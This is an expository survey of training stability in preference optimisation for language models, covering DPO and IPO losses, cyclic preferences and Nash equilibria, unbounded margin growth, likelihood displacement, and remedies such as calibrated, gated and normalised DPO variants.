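# Training stability of preference optimisation for language models

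## Preference data, objectives and what it means for training to be stable

Preference optimisation adjusts a language model using comparisons between answers. People, or a second model in their place, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and only then use comparisons, which are often easier to collect than expertly written answers. Roughly, preference training is stable when it converges to the policy that its objective defines and further training does not make the model worse. Several different failures are called instability, and distinguishing them requires some notation.

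Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests acknowledging the delay politely and giving a reason. The rejected one tells the student to say they were busy and leave the professor to deal with it. A record of preference data contains only the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected response $y_l$ (for "lose"). It doesn't include a grade for either response or a measure of how much better the preferred one was.

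For any prompt, a language model assigns each possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. This distribution is the policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$. Training usually starts from the fine-tuned model. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and training penalises the new policy for departing from it.

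### From comparisons to a policy

Most methods begin with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score $r(x,y)$, usually called its reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and certainty would need an infinite difference. Zeng and colleagues explain that the formula also follows from an older theory of choice in which people perceive each option's value with random noise.

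Given the scores, the usual aim is a policy that earns a high average reward without moving far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The KL weight $\beta$ sets the price of leaving. This problem has an exact solution:

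$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ back into the objective, which then becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. The formula also makes plain how much hangs on $\beta$. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

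Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible for a real model because it sums over every possible text. The classical pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), therefore fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, then trains the policy by trial and error to earn higher reward from that model.

### The DPO and IPO losses

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round both steps. They solved the formula above for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Only differences of reward matter there, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the margin

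$$h_\pi = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

that is, how far the policy has shifted towards the winner and away from the loser since it left the reference policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)\big]$$

averaged over the recorded comparisons. Each pair pulls on the policy with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h_\pi)$, so pairs that the policy still orders wrongly pull hardest, and the pull fades as the margin grows without ever reaching zero.

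Identity preference optimisation (IPO) starts from a different objective. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, dropped the scores and maximised the win rate itself against a fixed distribution of responses $\mu$, with the same KL penalty. The solution has the same shape as before, with $\Pr(y \succ \mu)$, the chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$, in place of the reward. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the odds between two responses can never move from their reference value by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. In terms of recorded pairs the loss is a squared error with a fixed target:

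$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(h_\pi - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right].$$

For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and 90% of comparisons between two responses favour the first. Minimising the IPO loss brings the margin to 4, while minimising the DPO loss brings it to about 22. If every comparison favours the first response, the IPO margin stops at 5, but the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite margin. Azar and colleagues also showed that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy when the Bradley-Terry model holds for the data. The argument between DPO and IPO is therefore largely about what happens when the model doesn't hold, or when there are too few data to tell whether it does.

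### Preferences that no score can represent

The Bradley-Terry assumption can fail in a more basic way, because pairwise preferences need not agree with any list of scores. For a fixed prompt, each entry $P_{ij}$ of the preference matrix $P$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person picks response $i$ over response $j$. The entries must satisfy $P_{ij} + P_{ji} = 1$, with one half on the diagonal, but are otherwise unrestricted.

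Suppose three voters rank three answers, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the last as C, A, B. Each voter is consistent, but two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. This is the Condorcet paradox. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the same two-thirds majorities from three people who each give every answer a numerical grade. Adding up the voters' win-loss tables, as *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) does, cancels the individual rankings and leaves only the cycle. No single set of scores can represent this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

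Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, barring ties, a reward function can score every majority winner above the loser if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. (The Bradley-Terry model is more restrictive, since its scores must also reproduce the size of each majority.) They also proved that, with at least three labellers whose rankings come from a fairly broad random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

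The frequency of cycles in practice is less settled. Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that, with only three responses, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. On all nine criteria in *TASTE* (2026), a set of professional designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, cycles were no more common than the 21% that random rankings would produce, and on four criteria they were significantly rarer. The most likely explanation is a weak shared ordering plus individual noise. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), Chen, He and colleagues built preference matrices for four responses at a time from human ratings, choosing at random which quality to compare for each pair. Although this method favours cycles, after filtering they had 118 cyclic matrices and 4,924 with a strongly consistent order. Cycles therefore seem to be a minority case among a handful of responses,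 but a language model can produce vastly more, and the theorem concerns large numbers.

### The preference game

If there may be no scores to maximise, the objective has to come from the comparisons themselves. Munos and colleagues proposed treating alignment as a game. Two players each submit a policy, each policy produces a response to the same prompt, and each player's payoff is its probability of winning the comparison. For policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, written as lists of probabilities, the payoff to the player who submits $\pi$ is

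$$V(\pi,\pi') = \sum_{i,j}\pi_i\,P_{ij}\,\pi'_j,$$

and the other player receives $1 - V(\pi,\pi')$. A Nash policy is one that maximises the payoff against the worst possible opponent. Such a policy always exists, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, and it wins at least half the time against any other policy.

When one response beats every other by a majority, the Nash policy always gives that response. Liu and colleagues showed that, barring ties, a Nash policy gives a single response only in this case. A cycle among some responses does not by itself force the policy to mix responses. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth is preferred to them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth.

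In practice each player also pays for leaving the reference policy. The regularised game has the payoff

$$V_\beta(\pi,\pi') = V(\pi,\pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and its equilibrium satisfies $\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref},i}\exp\big((P\pi)_i/\beta\big)$, where $(P\pi)_i$ is the win rate of response $i$ against the policy itself. This equilibrium is unique, and it generally differs from the Nash policy. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and a 90% majority for the first, the Nash policy gives the first response always. The regularised equilibrium gives it 98% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and only 60% of the time at $\beta=1$. A proof that some algorithm converges therefore leaves open which of these two policies it converges to.

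To measure how far a policy is from equilibrium one needs an opponent, because a policy's win rate against itself is exactly one half whatever the policy. The duality gap uses the best opponent available:

$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\pi) - \min_{\pi''}V(\pi,\pi'').$$

The two players are symmetric, so this equals twice the best opponent's win rate, minus one. It ranges from 0, which only a Nash policy attains, to 1, for a policy that some opponent always beats. Replacing $V$ with $V_\beta$ gives the corresponding gap for the regularised game.

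### A three-response game

Chen and colleagues analysed a game small enough to work by hand, and it is convenient for comparing methods by number. Each of three responses beats the next with probability $0.5 + a$. With $a = 0.4$ the preference matrix, read as row against column, is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The reference policy is uniform, giving each of the three responses probability 1/3. Every response wins half the time against a uniform opponent, so the uniform policy is the Nash policy. It is also the equilibrium of the regularised game for every $\beta$. This is convenient because all methods have the same target, but it means the game cannot show the bias that a KL penalty introduces elsewhere. A policy that always gives A has a duality gap of 0.8, because an opponent who always gives C beats it 90%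 of the time.

This cycle is stronger than any group of consistent judges could produce. A judge who ranks the three responses can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three majorities can average at most two thirds, which corresponds to $a = 1/6$. Reaching $a = 0.4$ requires judges who are individually inconsistent, as a model trained to predict preferences may be. The game exaggerates the difficulty to make the motion of a policy easy to see.

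### Four failures under one name

Parameters or log-probabilities can grow in magnitude without limit. This may be hard to notice, since raising a response's probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 hardly changes what users see, even as the logits keep climbing. It may also be obvious, as when the log-probability of a good response falls steadily.

A policy can cycle, repeatedly passing through the same region without settling, even though its probabilities stay within bounds and may never look extreme. This typically happens because each update favours whatever beats the current policy, and in a cyclic game, what beats the policy keeps changing as the policy changes.

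Collapse means that nearly all the probability ends up on one response. Chen and colleagues call a policy $\varepsilon$-collapsed when its top response has a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. A collapsed policy can be steady, in which case training has converged in the narrow sense. Whether collapse counts as a failure depends on the target. If one response beats all others, the Nash policy is also concentrated on that response, but in the three-response game a collapsed policy is as exploitable as a policy can be.

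Performance can also peak and then fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this for policies trained or selected against a learned reward model, and found that true quality is a predictable function of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning the function is $R(d) = d\,(c_1 - c_2\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the divergence and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fitted constants. It peaks at $d = e^{c_1/c_2 - 1}$.

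Performance can also rise and then fall as divergence grows when there is no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, with seven values of $\beta$ each, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and the runs with the weakest penalties often did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data. Win rates declined least with IPO and with the largest model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to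 100,000 would then raise the useful divergence by only about a quarter.

These failures can occur separately. If the objective measures quality poorly, a model can get worse even while training converges smoothly to the objective's optimum.

A falling loss does not rule out any of the four failures. The DPO loss keeps falling as margins grow without bound. Both losses depend only on the margin, so they can fall while the preferred response loses probability, provided that the rejected one loses more. This is called likelihood displacement. When a model trains in rounds on its own outputs, each round has new pairs and perhaps a new reference policy, so the loss can fall within every round while the policy cycles. Neither loss contains a term for variety among responses. The last failure has direct evidence from the summarisation experiments, which found no discernible relation, among models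 of a given size, between win rate and how accurately a model ordered the preference pairs. Training loss predicted win rate no better.

### The final policy and the average policy

Many convergence theorems for games apply only to the average of the policies produced during training, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t$, which is not itself a trained policy. Suppose that training on the three-response game produced a policy that always gives A, then one that always gives B, then one that always gives C, and kept repeating this cycle. Each policy has a duality gap of 0.8, but their average is uniform and has a gap of zero. An average-iterate guarantee can therefore hold even if the final policy never improves. Last-iterate convergence means that $\pi_T$ itself approaches the equilibrium.

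For a table of three probabilities the distinction hardly matters, because a running average is easy to keep. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, point out that averaging language models means storing and running every past model. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so saving the model after each of a thousand updates would take 14 terabytes. One could sample from the average by picking a past model at random for each response, but all of them would have to stay available, and computing a given response's probability would require running every one. Averaging the parameters takes little compute, but a network with averaged parameters does not generally produce the averaged probabilities.

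Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, divide game-based training methods by whether convergence is guaranteed for the last iterate or only for the average of the iterates, and consider last-iterate convergence more desirable. Plain mirror descent, the basic update that multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its current win rate, has only the average-iterate guarantee. Methods also differ in how fast they converge. Under linear convergence, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each update, so a factor of 0.9 cuts it to a hundredth in 44 updates. An error that shrinks as $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of updates, needs 100 updates to fall that far and 10,000 in total to fall by another factor of a hundred. Most of these theorems assume a tabular policy, with a separate parameter for every prompt and response. In a neural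 network the parameters are shared, so an update that raises the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others.

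## Divergence when training on a fixed set of comparisons

The DPO loss has no finite minimum for a pair whose labels all agree, so the policy can keep changing as long as training continues. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them meets this condition. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, point out that the models trained on such data have far more parameters than there are pairs, so little prevents them from fitting every label perfectly.

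### How the margin grows

Consider one prompt and a tabular policy. Each response $i$ has a logit $z_i$, which can be any number, and its probability is $e^{z_i}$ divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. That sum cancels from the margin, so $h_\pi$ equals $z_w - z_l$ plus a constant. For one pair, the slope of the DPO loss is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{dh_\pi} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h_\pi).$$

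A gradient step of size $\eta$ raises $z_w$ by $\eta\beta\sigma(-\beta h_\pi)$ and lowers $z_l$ by the same amount, so the margin grows by twice that. Starting from the reference policy, where the margin is zero, and treating the step number $t$ as continuous, one finds

$$e^{\beta h_\pi} + \beta h_\pi = 1 + 2\eta\beta^2 t, \qquad \text{so for large } t \qquad h_\pi \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(2\eta\beta^2 t\big).$$

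With $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is about 29 after 1,000 steps, 53 after 10,000 and 76 after 100,000. With $\beta = 1$, it is 7.6, 9.9 and 12.2 after the same numbers of steps. Each further tenfold increase in steps adds about $2.3/\beta$, so the KL weight $\beta$ affects how fast the margin grows but does not stop it from growing.

In the objective from which DPO is derived, $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty for leaving the reference policy. No finite weight can offset the infinite reward difference that the Bradley-Terry model requires for a preference probability of 1. Fisch and colleagues proved a version of this result for many pairs. If no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter, the DPO loss approaches its lowest value only as every pair's margin goes to infinity, for any $\beta > 0$.

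The slope of the IPO loss is $2\big(h_\pi - \frac{1}{2\beta}\big)$, which changes sign when the margin $h_\pi$ reaches its target, $\frac{1}{2\beta}$. Each gradient step multiplies the distance to the target by $1 - 4\eta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the margin reaches 4.9 after 100 steps and then settles at 5. If it overshoots, later steps bring it back.

In a neural network, the growth can continue even though the pairs share parameters and may conflict. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, used a linear approximation in which each margin changes in proportion to the change in the parameters. This reduces DPO to ordinary logistic regression. If some parameter change improves every margin at once, the direction of the accumulated update converges while its length keeps growing. The approximation may not hold throughout a long run, but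 in their experiments with GPT-2 the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses also kept growing, from 11.7 after one epoch (a full pass through the data) to 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. Both responses became less probable. The hardest pairs also gain influence as training continues. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top tenth of pairs accounted for 12% of the accumulated gradient weight after one epoch and 52% after three.

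### A better loss with two less probable responses

Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses from their values under the reference policy, so that $h_\pi = a_w - a_l$. Both losses depend only on this difference. Suppose both responses have log-probability −20 under the reference policy, and training lowers the chosen one to −30 and the rejected one to −60. Then $a_w = -10$, $a_l = -40$ and the margin $h_\pi$ is 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, although the chosen response is now 22,000 times less probable than under the reference policy.

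Probabilities sum to one, so other responses must have gained what these two lost. The amount is tiny, about four billionths, because any particular long text is improbable. The harm arises because a network changes the probabilities of many similar responses together. Texts that resemble the chosen one are likely to lose probability too, and their combined share can be large. The loss function does not determine which responses gain. Fisch and colleagues proved that, in the setting they studied, a policy can attain the lowest possible loss while giving nearly all its probability to responses that are not in the data. Such a policy must give the rejected responses zero probability, but the chosen ones need only have a probability above zero.

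A tabular policy trained on a single pair would not have behaved as in the example. The chosen response's logit rises, the rejected one's falls and the rest stay where they are, so the chosen response always gains. Shared parameters change this. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, expand one gradient step to first order. Writing $v_w$ and $v_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters, the result is

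$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\sigma(-\beta h_\pi)\big(\|v_w\|^2 - v_w\cdot v_l\big).$$

The first term in the brackets directly raises the probability of the chosen response. The second is the side effect of lowering the probability of the rejected response. When the two gradients point in similar directions and $v_l$ is large enough, the second term outweighs the first and the chosen response loses probability.

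The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, influences where the probability goes. Pushing down one token's log-probability raises the logit of each other token in proportion to that other token's current probability. Suppose the likely next tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rejected token is very improbable. A small push against the rejected token makes the 0.6 token more probable and the other two less probable. In DPO this effect cancels at the first token where the two responses differ, because both continue the same text there, but it doesn't cancel at later tokens, where the preceding texts differ.

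Mouiche and Bahi measured how log-probabilities changed in Pythia-410M after DPO on dialogues that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. On average, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.9 and that of the rejected ones by 26.4, while that of the model's most probable output rose by 5.9. They call this the squeezing effect, following earlier work by Ren and Sutherland.

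### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named likelihood displacement and worked out when it happens. Several groups had noticed the effect earlier and attributed it to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, long responses or the preceding fine-tuning. To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues trained each model on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement.

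Preference training can make the preferred response less likely, an effect called displacement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and raised that of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that gained included "No" and "Never". Some cases were harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants of "Yes" with different capitalisation or spacing. The pattern was the same when the initial fine-tuning was skipped and when IPO replaced DPO.

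A language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of that token's vector with a hidden state computed from the preceding text. Training moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the logit of any token whose vector aligns with this difference. Suppose the vectors have a single coordinate measuring strength of negation, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is −1. Moving the hidden state by that amount lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2. This reduces the loss because "No" falls less than "Never", but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1.

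For longer responses, the theory also involves the hidden states along the way. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states for each response, calling the sums $H_w$ and $H_l$, and define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This is the contrast from the first-order formula with the opposite sign, and with hidden states in place of gradients. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons labelled by GPT-4, choosing each group by its score. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in groups with low scores. The amount of difference in wording between the two responses did not predict displacement.

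The most worrying result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so training mostly made one refusal less likely relative to another. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates declined again.

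Fisch and colleagues give an even simpler example, a model that ignores word order. Suppose the chosen text is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the cat lay". The words "the" and "cat" appear in both, so they don't affect the margin, and training moves probability to "sat". Eventually the model's most probable text is "sat sat sat", and the probability of "the cat sat" goes to zero.

### Likelihood decay before a collapse

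Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found a similar decline in language models that learn to answer questions with a search engine. They trained the models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each question, scores each attempt by its final answer, and makes it more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the group's average. GRPO uses neither a preference loss nor a fixed set of pairs.

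At first the likelihood of correct attempts stayed flat while rewards rose. Between steps 60 and 120 the likelihood declined slowly, but gradients were stable and rewards were still rising, so the reward curve did not show that training was about to fail. After about step 120 the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

The cause again appears to be overlap between good and bad responses. By step 140, about 60% of the failed attempts began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt, so penalising the failures also penalised good searches. Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when the likelihood of an action falls, and only to the tokens responsible. This stabilised training and improved the question-answering results of Qwen2.5-3B by 45% relative to plain GRPO, which is fairly good evidence that the falling likelihood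 helps cause the collapse. DPO gives each pair less weight as its margin grows, which may be why it tends to drift gradually, whereas GRPO diverges suddenly.

### Remedies that set a finite target

A remedy can bound the margin, protect the chosen response, or only slow the drift. IPO bounds the margin. In the worked example, its loss rises from 25 to 625 because the margin of 30 is far above the target of 5. But if the chosen response falls from −20 to −30 and the rejected one from −20 to −35, the margin is 5 and the IPO loss is zero. IPO therefore does not directly protect the chosen response, which is consistent with the displacement that Razin and colleagues observed with it.

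Fisch and colleagues also use a squared loss, but they replace IPO's fixed target with the difference between two scores from a separate reward model, divided by $\beta$. The scores are finite, so the target margin is too, though it still constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. In summarisation experiments where they had made length a misleading cue, their method did better than DPO and IPO, especially in a version that allows for errors in the reward model. With unbiased data, the three methods did about equally well.

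Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) adds squared penalties that pull $a_w$ towards $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ and $a_l$ towards $-\frac{1}{2\beta}$. These penalties bound the margin and encourage a higher probability for the chosen response.

### Weakening the push against rejected responses

DPO-Shift, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, proposed, multiplies the rejected response's term by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

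$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_w - f\,a_l)\big)\big].$$

In the first-order formula, $v_w\cdot v_l$ becomes $f\,v_w\cdot v_l$, which weakens the side effect on the chosen response. Yang and colleagues proved that, after one step from the same parameters, the chosen response's log-probability differs from the DPO result by $(1-f)$ times a weighted average of $v_w\cdot v_l$. For a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, this inner product was positive in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, so the chosen response's log-probability is usually higher than under DPO. By the same theorem, the modification slows progress in ordering the two responses correctly for 81.7% of the pairs.

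This comparison with DPO covers a single step, and it doesn't show that the chosen response becomes more probable or that training converges. The loss still improves on its starting value whenever the chosen response's log-probability falls by less than $f$ times as much as the rejected one's. In the worked example with $f = 0.9$, it drops to 0.07. The margin has no bound either, because the loss keeps falling as the rejected response becomes less probable. In experiments with Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, Yang and colleagues did find higher probabilities for chosen responses than with DPO, and better scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

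Mouiche and Bahi weaken the push only where the rejected response is already improbable. Their loss replaces the constant $f$ with a gate:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_w - g\,a_l)\big)\big], \qquad g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s - c)\big).$$

Here $s$ is either the geometric mean or the 10th percentile of the rejected response's token probabilities. The gate $g$ is near one when $s$ is well above the threshold $c$, and $\alpha$ controls how abruptly it closes. Training treats $g$ as a constant when computing gradients.

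Suppose the rejected response in the worked example has 20 tokens. At a log-probability of −60, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.05, and with the default settings ($\alpha = 50$, $c = 0.1$) the gate is about 0.075. The loss is 1.10, up from 0.69 at the start, and the upward push on the chosen response has 14 times the weight it would have under DPO. So the gate reduces the side effect and makes the training signal for the chosen response fade more slowly.

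The gate cannot close completely, however. Its lowest value is 0.7% for the geometric mean and 44% for the version based on the 10th percentile. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the loss still approaches zero and the margin still grows, only more slowly. Mouiche and Bahi say as much in their analysis. The protection of the chosen response is an experimental finding. They compared several methods on Pythia-410M, measuring average changes in log-probability:

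| Method | Finite target for the margin | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | No | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | Yes | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | Yes | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | No | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | No | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

DPO-Shift barely helped here, which suggests that its benefit depends heavily on the model, the data or the choice of $f$. Bounding the margin prevented most of the damage to chosen responses, even without explicitly protecting them, and Cal-DPO came close to the gated methods. With the gate, chosen responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Plain DPO was not always harmful, since it left the probability of chosen responses almost unchanged in LLaMA-7B on the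 dialogue data and raised it on UltraFeedback. The evidence that the gate improves the answers themselves is weaker. AI judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the test used only 30 prompts, too few to distinguish the lower figures from chance.

### Preserving the pair's total probability

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, start from the observation that the DPO loss places no value on the two responses' combined probability. They describe a model that gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and then learns from a single comparison that B is better than A. If A falls to 0.1 and B to 0.2, for example, the order is right, but C now has probability 0.7, although the data contain no information about it. Their method, N-DPO, adds the penalty

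$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If the sum stays constant, the chosen response must gain when the rejected one loses. This protects the chosen response, at least to the extent that the penalty holds, but the rejected response can still approach zero and take the margin to infinity.

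Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens account for much of the displacement. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most tokens changed by less than 2.5 units of log-probability, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10. One very improbable token is enough to make a whole response improbable, which helps explain why a model can write better answers even as the probability of the chosen responses falls. With the penalty, the same model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, rose by more than 20% in relative terms.

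Another option is to stop using the preference loss on pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart. About half of UltraFeedback's pairs have ratings less than one point apart, and Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that DPO gave worse results when trained on pairs with similar ratings. They use DPO for the clearer pairs and ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response for the 7,387 closest ones. Fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the chosen response without training against a similar rejected one. For the remaining pairs, the DPO loss still places no limit on the margin.

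### Clipping and repeated passes over the data

Repeated passes over the data make unbounded margins more of a practical problem, because each pass adds training steps but no new information. The summarisation experiments described earlier showed that even one pass can be too long. *ACPO* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that process images and text. Under DPO, the chosen response's log-probability relative to the reference policy rose briefly, then fell markedly after step 1,000.

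Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, try to make data reuse safe with clipping, a technique from reinforcement learning. Their method, P²O, saves a snapshot of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, takes $K$ gradient steps on one batch and then saves a new snapshot. With $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ for each response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\min(m,\,m_{\text{clip}})\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad m = \beta(\rho_w a_w - \rho_l a_l),$$

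where $m_{\text{clip}}$ is the same expression with each $\rho$ restricted to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The defaults are $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $K = 3$.

Clipping is meant to limit movement between snapshots, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the total movement can still grow without bound. The added KL penalty does not prevent this by itself, because it stays finite even when the rejected response's probability reaches zero. Their theorems do not rule out divergence either. One bounds the KL divergence from the snapshot if every response in the dataset has a ratio within the clipping range. However, clipping a term in the loss does not force the ratios to stay in that range, and the KL divergence also depends on responses outside the dataset. Another theorem shows that the average squared gradient falls to a small floor, but this can happen even as training diverges,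 because DPO's gradient vanishes as its margin goes to infinity.

The formula has another problem when the policy is far from the reference policy. Just after a snapshot, the upward push on the chosen response contains a factor of $1 + a_w$. Liu and colleagues treat this factor as close to one, which is reasonable when the policy has hardly moved. In the worked example it is −9, so the update would push the chosen response down further. P²O therefore does not protect the chosen response in general, and at best it slows the drift.

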